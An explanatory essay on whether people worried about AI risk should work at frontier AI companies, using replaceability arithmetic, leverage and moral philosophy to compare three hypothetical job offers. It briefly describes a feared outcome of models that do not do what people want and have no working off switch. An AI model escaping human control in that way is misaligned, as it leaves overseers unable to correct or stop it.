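# Leverage, cooperation and motivated reasoning in deciding whether to work for an AI company

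## What is the decision, and how do effective altruists approach it?

Effective altruism is a loosely organised movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how a person's time and money can do the most good. Career choice matters a great deal to them because most people spend far more hours working than volunteering. Some believe advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe and want their work to help prevent one. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general AI models, offer many of these people well-paid jobs. Effective altruists disagree about whether accepting such a job would lower the risk, raise it or change very little.

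The Standard's *Effective Altruism* traces the movement to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. He argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance to found GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away at least 10% of their income. Global poverty is still one of the movement's three main causes, along with factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk. AI falls under the last of these and now gets most of the attention, but Olvera (2026) writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that many members, including some who work on AI safety, do not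 believe that AI will kill everyone.

### Why AI companies hire people who worry about AI

People with AI-risk views hold that advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing a global catastrophe, and that reducing this chance is a priority. Their reasons vary. Nobody yet has a dependable method for making very powerful systems do what people intend, company and government rules may fail to contain the danger, and someone could steal a powerful model and misuse it. They think faster progress makes each problem worse because it leaves less time to solve it. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez describes the outcome many of them fear most, in which models surpass people in every way, do not do what people want, and no longer have a working off switch. She thinks the point of no return could come within 12 to 18 months if AI soon matches the best human researchers.

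Many people reject all this. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), effective accelerationists expect AI to bring medical advances, higher productivity and better living standards, and want development to speed up.

AI companies recruit people who worry about AI, and the founders of the industry's two best-known firms included people with the same worry. Elon Musk helped create OpenAI in 2015 to guard against the threat he saw in AI, according to The Standard. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers later left to found Anthropic, which they presented as the more safety-conscious company. According to the blog essay *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, Anthropic raised $580 million for "AI safety and research", mostly from effective altruists and from rationalists, members of a related online community with similar concerns.

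Another, simpler reason is that the companies need the skills. Safety jobs require technical ability and a thorough understanding of the risks, and people who have spent years worrying about AI are more likely than most engineers to have both. Companies also have reason to keep such people on their side. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the companies fear their own staff will come to see them as the villains, which would make it harder to hire and keep the people they need.

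People have moved both into and out of AI companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains why he left a grant-maker, where he had led research on the stakes of transformative AI, to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives.

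### What kinds of job are on offer

Capabilities work is work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or their developer more successful. This includes the researchers who train larger models, and the second criterion adds far more jobs, such as those in sales, marketing, fundraising and human resources. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people who want to do good with their careers. Its career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) classes the vast majority of jobs at these companies as capabilities work. It says that training bigger models on more data probably speeds up progress the most. Fine-tuning a finished model or building applications on top of it contributes less directly, although good products attract investment, which pays for the next model.

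Safety work aims mainly to reduce the chance of catastrophe, through research, security, policy or evaluation. Inside a company it includes alignment research (getting models to do what people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), writing the company's rules for releasing new systems, and protecting models from theft. Staff there can use stronger models, more computing power and more information than outsiders can. However, work labelled as safety does not necessarily reduce risk. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's ratings of their answers, began as an alignment technique and helped make models controllable, but it has arguably also sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but acknowledges that people disagree sharply about which parts do.

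The same skills are useful outside the companies, in think tanks, universities, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities. These employers generally pay less, but their staff are less likely to speed up AI by accident and do not depend on one company's success for their income.

Founding an AI start-up is a separate option, because the founder chooses the product and nobody else has already judged whether it helps. *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* reports that safety-minded founders get contradictory answers about this depending on whom they ask. Critics tell a founder who wants to evaluate models that the start-up would be doing, for free, work the big companies should do themselves, and they tell one who wants to automate research that this is really capabilities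 work.

### An engineer with three offers

A hypothetical engineer with views on AI risk has three job offers. Offer A is a product engineering job at a frontier AI company, paying $500,000 a year. Offer B is a job on the same company's safety team, at the same pay. Offer C is a job at an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, paying $200,000 a year.

The set-up separates two questions that people tend to treat as one. A and B have the same employer and salary, so a preference between them has to rest on the work itself. B and C are both safety work, so the question there is whether working inside the company is better for the world, though the $300,000 difference in pay complicates the comparison. In real life, A and B can be harder to separate during hiring. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who had applied for jobs that reduce catastrophic risk.

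Effective altruists bring four ideas to a choice like hers. None of them is peculiar to AI.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. A passer-by who phones for an ambulance after three other people have already phoned has almost none. If the engineer takes offer A, her impact is the difference between what the company achieves with her and what it would achieve without her, plus any effect of her not working wherever else she might have gone.

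Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that a choice gives up. Someone who lets a cousin live rent-free in a spare room spends no money but gives up the $600 a month a lodger would have paid. So to justify choosing product engineering, the engineer has to show that it would do more good than both the safety team and the nonprofit. The nonprofit job has an opportunity cost too, because she could have given away part of the $300,000 she forgoes.

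Leverage is the change in an outcome that one extra unit of a person's time or money produces. A food bank with thirty packers and one driver gains almost nothing from another packer, but might double its deliveries with a second driver. The effect of the next person is what matters, and it can be small even when the work as a whole is very important. A small team of evaluators might gain more from this engineer than a large product department would, but access to the company's unreleased models might make her more useful on its safety team than anywhere outside the company.

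Cooperativeness means giving weight to the aims, trust and reasonable expectations of other people, including those who disagree, when choosing what to work on. A cooperative gardener with every right to cut down a hedge would first talk to the neighbour who relies on it for shade, and might only trim it. The engineer's choice likewise affects colleagues who share information with her on the understanding that they want the same thing, and members of the public who would bear the risk if the company made a mistake.

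### Why an optimist might still turn down commercial work

Even if AI progress is good, it does not follow that someone should take offer A, because leverage and cooperativeness also matter. This argument does not affect the inference that they should avoid the offer if AI progress is bad.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, joined a dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum over Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate human work. In a parenthetical remark, he expressed sympathy for the view that founding the company was unlikely to be the best altruistic choice, even for people who shared its founders' beliefs. He wrote that something with more leverage probably existed and that cooperativeness deserved some weight.

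If the engineer came to welcome faster AI, she would think product engineering does some good. But investors already pay well for that work, so one more engineer would probably add little to a very large effort. An optimist with altruistic aims would look for useful work that investors neglect, such as adapting AI tools for clinics that cannot pay for them. Many people also think that faster AI endangers their lives. If two projects look about equally good but one alarms many thoughtful people, that is a reason to choose the other.

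An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours tried to quantify the leverage half of the argument. Around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher makes the field larger by 1/6,000. The adviser was defending the opposite choice, though, arguing that because one person adds so little, someone worried about AI can do capabilities work for a while and learn a great deal while causing hardly any harm. But if one more engineer barely speeds AI up, she also does little good in the eyes of those who welcome it.

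However, the figure is crude because it treats all researchers as interchangeable. It also fits poorly with the same review's observation that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of talent. If they are, a good engineer adds more than her share of the headcount, which somewhat strengthens the optimist's case for offer A.

The cooperative half has a different weakness, which is that people object to plans on both sides. Chris Leong complained that founding Mechanize damaged the trust on which open collaboration about AI risk depends. Accelerationists object just as firmly to attempts to slow AI down, and Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Cooperativeness cannot require a person to drop every plan that somebody dislikes,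 so it has to depend on how serious the objection is and what the objectors stand to lose.

Even with these weaknesses, the argument shifts the burden of proof to people who say a commercial AI job is the best thing they could do for the world. They need to show more than that AI progress is good, and a large salary gives them a motive not to check whether their claim is true. The argument is no objection to taking such a job because it is interesting or pays well.

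### The standard advice

People in the engineer's position usually start with the career review from 80,000 Hours, first published in June 2023 and substantially updated in August 2024. Its recommendation is "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours thinks a job at a frontier AI company is the best option for some of its readers, and that some of these jobs might be extremely harmful.

The two versions reach the same verdict with a different emphasis. In 2023 80,000 Hours thought that advancing AI capabilities was probably harmful overall, but that many such roles, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. It described the leading companies as reasonably inclined towards safety and declined to say which of them people should work for. In 2024 it was more cautious. It advised readers to avoid roles that mainly boost the company unless they trust its leadership enough to feel "awesome"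 about helping it succeed, and it listed several concerns about OpenAI in particular. On that advice, the engineer should probably refuse offer A. The review recommends jobs like offer B, and it says that alternatives like offer C avoid many of the drawbacks. It does not rank B and C for everyone, since the choice depends partly on whether she questions what her employer tells her, resists social pressure, and could afford to quit.

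The review's advice is considered opinion, with little measurement behind it. It draws on three surveys of people whom 80,000 Hours regards as experts. For the first, 80,000 Hours approached 22 people, and the 11 who responded disagreed with one another. The review also discloses a conflict of interest. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This conflict is relevant where the review credits Anthropic with setting an example for its competitors. It does not make the advice wrong, and the review does not read like recruiting material.

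The greater problem is that the review is old. Apart from a few later edits, its descriptions of companies date from 2024, and it names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as the leaders "as of summer 2024". It also assumes that the decisive systems may be a few decades away, which gives a young engineer time to build up experience first. By late 2026 the same organisation was giving more urgent advice. 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026) includes an October post that tells staff at AI companies to reassess whether their current project is still their best opportunity, and to move at once if it is not. In November Wiblin accused Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind of serious scandals within a few weeks of one another. Rodriguez, who used to answer "Yeah, maybe" when people asked whether they should switch to AI safety, now tells them to do it. This urgency is a strong reason against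 product engineering, but it does not settle whether the engineer would be more useful on the company's safety team or at the nonprofit.

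## Would someone else do the job anyway?

The advice against product engineering assumes that the company would achieve less if the engineer turned down the job. She might doubt this, because many people apply to frontier AI companies and the recruiter could offer the job to the next candidate. Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if she did not. If she is completely replaceable, accepting offer A does no harm, but by the same reasoning, accepting the safety job or the nonprofit job would do no good.

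### The doctor who saves one life instead of ten

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines a graduate called Sophie who could work for a charity in a poor country and save ten lives a week. Such jobs are competitive, so if she declines, the charity will hire someone else, who might save nine. In that case, Sophie taking the job would save only one additional life a week.

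MacAskill then applies the same subtraction to jobs that cause harm. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company and gives away much of her pay. The company's carbon emissions hurt people, but it would have hired another engineer anyway, and there is no reason to think Sophie would emit more than that engineer. She might emit less, since she cares about the climate. Nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people who receive her donations are better off. MacAskill concludes that even the people the company harms would ask her to accept if they understood all this.

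He does not defend working as a hit man or a drug dealer, however generous the donations. He also accepts that a financial trader harms different people than her replacement would have, because she speculates on different commodities. He thinks taking that job can still be right if the harm is an unintended side effect and the donations do far more good.

The petrochemical example depends on Sophie's skill having little effect on how much carbon the company emits. In Offer A, however, a better product engineer makes better products, which help pay for the next model. If the engineer believes that building that model is dangerous, she should expect to add more to the danger than a less skilled person in the same job would.

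### How much the company gains

In its early days, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job was typically near zero, and used this as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. It apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It worried that the argument had also put people off joining good organisations, including 80,000 Hours.

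Its main point was that nobody knows how large the discount for replaceability should be. An employer that loses its first choice may find nobody else suitable at the same salary and leave the post empty. If it hires someone else, that person will probably do the job less well. If the first choice takes the job, the candidate who misses out does something else, which may matter too.

80,000 Hours makes a similar reply about AI companies. Hiring rounds select imperfectly for performance, but an offer is still evidence that the engineer would do better work than the next candidate. The companies also seem short of talent. 80,000 Hours adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to count as an important factor, but an effect can be large even if it is hard to estimate. Simple arithmetic shows what the answer depends on.

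Let the work that the next candidate would do count as one unit. Let *q* be the margin by which the engineer would outperform that candidate, so that she does 1 + *q* units. Let *f* be the chance that hiring her adds a worker instead of displacing one. With probability *f*, the company gains all of her work. With probability 1 − *f*, it gains only the difference between her and the other candidate, which is *q*. Its expected gain is therefore:

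*f*(1 + *q*) + (1 − *f*)*q* = *f* + *fq* + *q* − *fq* = *f* + *q*

If *f* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.1, the company gains 0.4 of a worker. The engineer does 1.1 units of work, so she adds about 36% of what she appears to add.

In MacAskill's example of the charity doctor, *f* is zero. She saves ten lives a week and her replacement would save nine, so *q* is one ninth. Her impact is therefore one ninth of nine lives, which is the one life a week MacAskill credits her with. If there were a 30% chance that the charity would otherwise have left the post empty (*f* = 0.3), her impact would average 3.7 lives a week.

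A refusal can matter even if the post is only empty for a while. If the company would take six months to fill a two-year job, it would lose a quarter of the work, which has the same effect as an *f* of 0.25. *f* is close to zero at a company with one vacancy and fifty strong applicants, and close to one at a company that hires everyone who passes its interviews, because each refusal leaves that company with one worker fewer. 80,000 Hours advises candidates to ask an employer what it would do if it could not hire them. A recruiter who wants the engineer to accept may exaggerate how badly the company needs her, so she should also find out how long similar posts have stayed open.

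The margin *q* can be negative. An engineer who joined the company and deliberately worked slowly might hold it back. But with *f* at 0.3, the company would still benefit from hiring her unless she did at least 30% less than the next candidate, and her manager would probably notice a shortfall that large.

The same discount applies to good work. If the engineer says offer A is harmless because anyone could do it, she has to say offer B is useless for the same reason, unless *f* or *q* is higher on the safety team. They may well be, because safety roles often require rare skills and years of experience. If so, replaceability strengthens the case for the safety job more than it excuses the product job.

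### Where the other candidate goes

With these figures, there is a 70% chance that somebody else misses out when the engineer accepts offer A. That person takes another job, perhaps displacing someone who takes a third job and displaces someone else. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) calls this the Iteration Effect and uses it to criticise the simple comparison between a worker and their replacement.

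Suppose the displaced candidate goes to a rival AI company, where the chance of adding a worker is again 0.3. On average the rival gains 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21 of a worker, so the industry gains 0.61 instead of 0.4. If each displaced candidate in turn kept trying AI companies until one of them added a worker, the industry would gain 1.1 workers, which is all of the engineer's work. The discount disappears because the industry has one more person than it would have had without her.

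Some people will leave the industry instead. Let *r* be the chance that a displaced candidate seeks another AI job, and assume that later candidates are all equally good. Each step in the chain then adds (1 − *f*)*r* times as much as the step before, and the total is *q* + *f* / (1 − (1 − *f*)*r*). If displaced candidates always leave AI, the industry gains 0.4 of a worker. If half of them stay, it gains 0.56.

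For harmful work, much depends on what the other candidate does next. Someone who nearly got a job at one frontier AI company has a good chance of getting one at another, which makes offer A look worse than it does under the simple formula. Offer A looks better if the other candidate would write software for a hospital, because the hospital would gain something, even though the AI company would still gain 0.4 of a worker.

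When the work is useful, it is better if the other candidate stays in the field. Suppose the engineer takes offer C and displaces someone who cares just as much about AI risk. If that person joins a different evaluator, safety work gains more than 0.4 of a worker. If they instead become a product engineer at an AI company, some of the benefit is lost. If there is a 50% chance of this, and *f* is 0.3 there too, capabilities work gains 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.1 of a worker. Safety organisations therefore have a reason to help good applicants they reject find other safety jobs.

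80,000 Hours gives no measurements of *f*, *q* or *r* for AI companies, and an engineer who wants the job could easily choose values to excuse taking it. Even so, the total for offer A is hard to reduce to zero. The company would have to be certain to fill the post, and the next candidate would have to be just as good and unable or unwilling to add to the workforce of any other AI company.

### George and the weapons laboratory

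If the total really was zero, the engineer could use the replacement excuse, which is the claim that a harmful act is justified because someone else would have done it anyway. Experimenters have studied how readily people use this excuse, and philosophers have asked whether it is valid.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams published their best-known example in 1973. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* describes George, who has just finished a PhD in chemistry and is struggling to find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which strains the family and harms their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George refuses because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that he is not keen on it either, but that the job will not go away if George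 turns it down. He says another chemist would take the job and pursue the research with much more zeal.

Williams chose these details so that the consequences favour accepting. George's family would have enough money, and the weapons would be developed more slowly. In the terms used above, *f* is zero and *q* is negative.

#### The consequentialist answer

The philosopher Jonathan Glover defends consequentialism, which judges an act by its results. His 1975 paper, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it", showed that this approach condemns harmful jobs more often than people expect, even though it seems to require George to take the job.

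Glover distinguishes the claim that an act makes very little difference from the claim that it makes none. He answers the first claim by describing a hundred hungry bandits who raid a village at lunchtime, each stealing one villager's plate of a hundred beans. When they return a week later, they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, and every bandit leaves believing that he has harmed nobody. But the villagers have lost their whole lunch again. Glover concludes that when a hundred such acts add up to a real harm, each person has caused a hundredth of it.

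A tiny share of an enormous risk can be worse than most of the harm that people do in ordinary jobs, so an engineer can't dismiss her contribution just because she would be one employee among thousands. To take invented numbers, suppose that a company's 5,000 staff together raise by one percentage point the chance of a catastrophe that would kill a billion people. That amounts to ten million expected deaths, or 2,000 for each employee if the risk grows steadily with the number of staff. If hiring the engineer increases the staff by only 0.4 of a worker, her share is still 800 expected deaths.

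The claim that an act makes no difference at all is harder to answer. Glover's example is a scientist who works on chemical weapons and says, correctly, that someone else would do it if he did not. Glover tells him to consider the side effects of his choice. If he refuses, he can look for more useful research, which his replacement probably would not have done. His refusal might slightly lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job and secretly worked slowly, he would have to lie all the time, and he might find it hard to avoid lying elsewhere or to respect himself.

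Side effects can also build on one another, which Glover calls a spiral. When people sell a weak currency, others lose confidence and sell too. An engineer's refusal might encourage a colleague to refuse, and then another. In most cases it will probably encourage nobody, but a consequentialist should give some weight to the chance that it will.

Glover admits that side effects will not always be enough to justify refusing a job. A little-known scientist with a large family and almost no hope of other work might have no good reason to refuse, and Glover thinks we should then accept that taking the job is right. He adds that it may be better not to advertise this conclusion, because careless or selfish people would misuse it.

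The engineer's position differs from that scientist's. She has two other well-paid offers, and the next candidate is likely to be less able, with nothing to suggest they would be more reckless. If she believes that product engineering raises the risk of catastrophe, the theory that implies George should take the laboratory job also implies that she should decline offer A, unless the pay or the experience would let her do much more good elsewhere.

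#### The integrity answer

Williams thought that utilitarians ask George the wrong question. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) describes his two complaints. Utilitarians hold George responsible for what other people do, including what a keen rival plans to do. They also expect him to set aside his deepest commitments whenever other people's behaviour means that doing so would have better consequences. Williams thought that nobody could live like this and keep their integrity.

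MacAskill grants that George has a strong reason to refuse, but says that many people in controversial jobs are different. Some have no commitment that the job violates, and others have one that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may hate the idea of working for an oil company because such companies usually damage the climate. If she could do more for the climate by working there and donating her pay, her deeper commitment would favour taking the job. MacAskill points to Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm his father co-owned to support Karl Marx's research, even though he hated the work.

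For the engineer, integrity counts against offer A because she wants to prevent the catastrophe that she thinks the company's products bring closer. Engels could have answered this objection by naming the research his wages paid for. The engineer would need an equally definite answer, and "I might have some influence one day" would not be enough.

A weakness of the integrity answer is that it places the most restrictions on the people who care most. An engineer who had never worried about AI could take the same job, do the same damage and keep her integrity. Strong feelings can also be wrong. Glover gives the example of an atheist whose parents took him to church every week and who still feels guilty about staying in bed on Sunday mornings.

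#### The complicity answer

Someone who knowingly helps with a wrong is complicit in it, however they feel about the work, and shares the blame even if the wrong would have happened without them. For example, 80,000 Hours pointed out in its 2015 apology that if a hit man is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong for you to shoot the victim first.

Glover discusses a closely related idea, which he names after the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn. In his Nobel lecture, Solzhenitsyn said that a brave person does not take part in lies. Lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not with that person's help. Glover admires people who live this way but rejects the principle, because other people will probably suffer so that they can keep their own hands clean. He compares them to an old woman in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel is pulling her out of a lake of fire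 with an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

The objection that refusing a job keeps your own hands clean at other people's expense has force in George's case, where the keener rival would speed up the weapons work, but little against the engineer. Her refusal leaves nobody worse off if the next candidate would do exactly what she would have done, and it makes other people safer if the next candidate would do less.

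People also readily spread the blame for harm. A critic of MacAskill's views on finance, writing for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, pointed out that donors can feel wholly responsible for the good they do but less responsible for the harm, because they share it with others. An engineer makes this mistake if she counts every pound she gives away but only a small part of the danger she adds.

It seems more reasonable to judge complicity by what a person's work is for than by whether it makes the company stronger, which would also make the company's customers, its landlord and the safety team that makes it look responsible complicit. Product engineers are there to help the company succeed, whereas a good safety researcher is there to make its models less dangerous. On that view, complicity counts heavily against offer A and only a little against offer B. It counts against neither for someone who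 thinks the company is doing nothing wrong.

### When a harmful job might be acceptable

80,000 Hours no longer thinks it is much of a defence that someone else would do the job anyway. In *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which MacAskill co-wrote, it says people should almost never choose a career that directly causes serious harm, even if they expect it to do more good overall. Every job does some harm (a doctor will eventually make a fatal mistake), so the advice depends on how much harm a job does and in what way.

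Some of its reasons are ethical. The job might violate people's rights, and even someone who thinks only results matter should allow for being wrong. In a survey of 931 philosophers, only 24% accepted or leaned towards that view, called consequentialism. Other reasons are practical. A harmful job can damage a person's reputation and character, and it can encourage others to take similar jobs. People also tend to overestimate the good they will do, especially when they stand to gain money or status. Often a similar job would do nearly as much good without the harm.

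80,000 Hours suggests rough thresholds for exceptions. Its impression is that many philosophers would allow a serious harm if the benefits were about 100 times larger. People who care mostly about consequences might accept ten times, and those who care most about moral rules might want more than 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, two to five times might be enough. If the benefits fall short of the top threshold, 80,000 Hours tells readers to check whether they are using people as a means, whether those people consent, and whether the arrangement is exploitative or unjust.

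Its main example is someone who earns $200,000 a year in finance and gives $50,000 of it to a malaria-prevention charity. It estimates that these donations would save about seven lives a year and do over 50 times more good than an average finance job does harm. That is below 100, so the type of job matters. Tricking people into mortgages they cannot afford is wrong, whatever the donations achieve, but trading against wealthy investors who know the risks is probably fine.

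Offer A does badly on this test. The engineer would not intend a catastrophe, so any harm would be a side effect, but the people who might die in one have not agreed to the risk. The benefits are also unclear. She thinks the main effect of the work is harmful, so her donations or later career would have to make up for it. The thresholds are meant for cases where people know the size of the harms and benefits, and nobody can estimate the danger from AI that precisely. Still, they imply that seeming to do slightly more good than harm is not enough to justify taking the job.

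For AI in particular, 80,000 Hours suggests avoiding any job if one of its main effects would be to make transformative AI arrive sooner. Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to transform society, and the rule applies until somebody works out how to build it safely. 80,000 Hours calls the rule "pretty reasonable" but does not think it is always decisive.

It allows exceptions when the work probably reduces risk more than it speeds up AI development, as some alignment research does. It also takes seriously the argument that slowing down now could make things worse later. If companies kept building more computing power while research on models stalled, a later breakthrough could cause a sudden jump in what AI can do, leaving less time to study models that are worrying but not yet dangerous. OpenAI has made a version of this argument, but 80,000 Hours notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief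 executive, undermined it by pursuing large projects to increase the supply of computing power. The argument is a poor defence of offer A too, because successful products help pay for more computing power.

Offer A could fall under the exception for an unusually responsible company. If such a company stays ahead, it may keep less careful competitors from setting the pace, so helping it succeed could reduce risk even if AI arrives sooner. The engineer would need good evidence that her employer is that responsible. Its staff will tell her it is, but their opinion is weak evidence because they work there partly because they believe it.

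Some people think there should be no exceptions while nobody has a plan for making AI safe, and many of them want to pause AI development until somebody does. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, one expert tells readers to make sure their work is not contributing to humanity's destruction, "or don't work". This expert would still accept a job at an AI company that stays behind the frontier and keeps its research secret. Another proposes a rule against advancing capabilities, but adds that anyone who has to do so should do it in private. Others in the survey are much more relaxed, including the adviser who compared one extra researcher with the 6,000 authors at NeurIPS.

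Under a strict rule, a person with a $500,000 offer cannot talk herself into being an exception. But the rule would also forbid useful safety research that happens to speed up AI. For offer A, the strict rule and the 80,000 Hours rule give the same answer unless the engineer has great confidence in the company. They disagree more about offer B, because a safety team can both reduce the danger from a model and help to sell it.

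## Where does one more person's work have the most leverage?

In the worked example, an employer gains 0.4 of a worker when the engineer accepts its offer. The amount of good or harm this causes depends on what everyone else is already doing.

### Why small fields gain more from a newcomer

The first people in a field can choose the problems that bring the most benefit for the least effort, leaving less rewarding ones for later arrivals. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that in areas with many unrelated problems, results grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources people put in. Each doubling then adds about the same amount, so going from 100 workers to 200 achieves about as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000.

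Suppose a field of *n* workers produces *k* ln *n*, where ln is the natural logarithm and *k* measures how much the field's work matters. One more worker adds:

*k* ln(*n* + 1) − *k* ln *n* = *k* ln(1 + 1/*n*) ≈ *k*/*n*

If the value of a field of *n* people is *k* ln *n*, doubling the field adds *k* ln 2, or about 0.69*k*, whatever its size. Safety and commercial AI work have the same *k* if doubling one matters as much as doubling the other. One more person then adds about *k*/1,000 to a safety field of 1,000 people, which is 50 times what one more person adds to a commercial field of 50,000.

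Some evidence supports the rule. American regulators approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate while spending on drug research grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce, although Cotton-Barratt accepts that other causes may have contributed. He calls the rule a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, and expects it to fail at the very beginning and end of a field. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in young ones.

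That difference hardly affects the comparison. If safety follows the square root and commercial AI follows the logarithm, one more safety worker counts about 42 times as much as one more commercial AI worker, instead of 50 times, assuming that doubling either field matters equally. The result depends far more on that assumption. If doubling commercial AI mattered 50 times as much as doubling safety work, the smaller field would lose its advantage.

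### How large are the two fields?

The best staff figures for a frontier company come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with American regulators in October before the company sold shares to the public. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), which takes both figures from the filing. The evidence on OpenAI is weaker. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* relays a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed people, that OpenAI had 4,500 staff in March and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year.

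Together that makes about 9,800 people, including sales and office staff. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would add more. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a much wider measure and found about 1.6 million American job postings for AI development between January 2010 and February 2026. Postings are a poor guide to how many people work in the field, because companies advertise the same post again when someone leaves, and many of these companies are far from the frontier. The 50,000 in the example is an illustration, and the ratio depends on where you draw the boundary.

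A September 2025 count estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, up from 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on governance, policy or advocacy. Its compiler searched for organisations and estimated their staff from their websites. Readers pointed out that the count missed Chinese groups and academics who do safety research without calling it that, and that it included people at broad ethics institutes whose work has little to do with catastrophic risk. It also listed one organisation twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The true figure could easily be several hundred higher or lower.

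Anthropic and OpenAI alone therefore employ about nine times as many people as the safety field did in 2025. If doubling either workforce mattered equally, one more safety worker would matter about nine times as much as one more employee at these companies. That is a large advantage, but well short of 50 times.

The gap in money is wider. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion of it, and has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives $900.9 billion for long-term purchases and leases, most of them for computing. OpenAI raised $110 billion in one round early in the year, and Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) reported another $11 billion in November.

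Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what each major AI safety funder gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The entries add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Many entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives it to another. The 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November. Neither total covers what companies and governments spend on their own safety teams.

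Money a company raises may last for years, so annual income is a fairer comparison. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 18 times what Manifund expects safety funders to give in all of 2026.

More than half of the safety money comes from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. In its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of AI safety grantmaking gives totals for technical safety, security and building up the field: $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and a forecast of over $1 billion in 2026. The same piece says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Coefficient Giving has a reason to say this because it is trying to attract applicants, but it is also putting money into the work, including $160 million for one new alignment organisation. If funding triples in a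 year and the number of capable people grows more slowly, each of them has more money to work with.

Headcounts leave out the work that AI systems do. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Lines of code are a bad measure of progress, but the trend could reduce one person's leverage. One more worker still adds the same fraction to the field's output if AI tools multiply everyone's output equally, but adds less if AI systems increasingly work without people.

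### When the smaller field is the wrong choice

A field can be small because it does not matter. If ten people study the buttons on medieval coats, an eleventh would expand the field by a tenth but do the world little good, because *k* in the formula is tiny. Anyone who cites the safety field's small size as a reason to join it has to argue separately that its work reduces the danger.

*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that neglect is a weak sign of a good opportunity when other people share your values, know the facts and behave fairly rationally, because they would already have taken the best opportunities. It is more useful to look for work that matters more to you than to everyone else. This argument does little to support offer A, because investors fund AI products for profit, and their lack of interest in independent evaluations is weak evidence about whether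 those evaluations prevent catastrophes. The argument is stronger within the safety field. If Coefficient Giving has looked at a line of research and declined to fund it, the engineer should find out why before she concludes that everyone has overlooked it.

A shortage of supervisors can waste newcomers' time and other people's. By one estimate, AI safety research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice as many as the whole field employed a year earlier, but organisations struggle to find senior researchers, research managers and experienced operations staff. A beginner who needs several hours of a senior researcher's time each week may add very little, while someone who can manage five beginners may add more than the formula predicts. Before accepting offer C, the engineer should ask who would supervise her and what that person would otherwise be doing.

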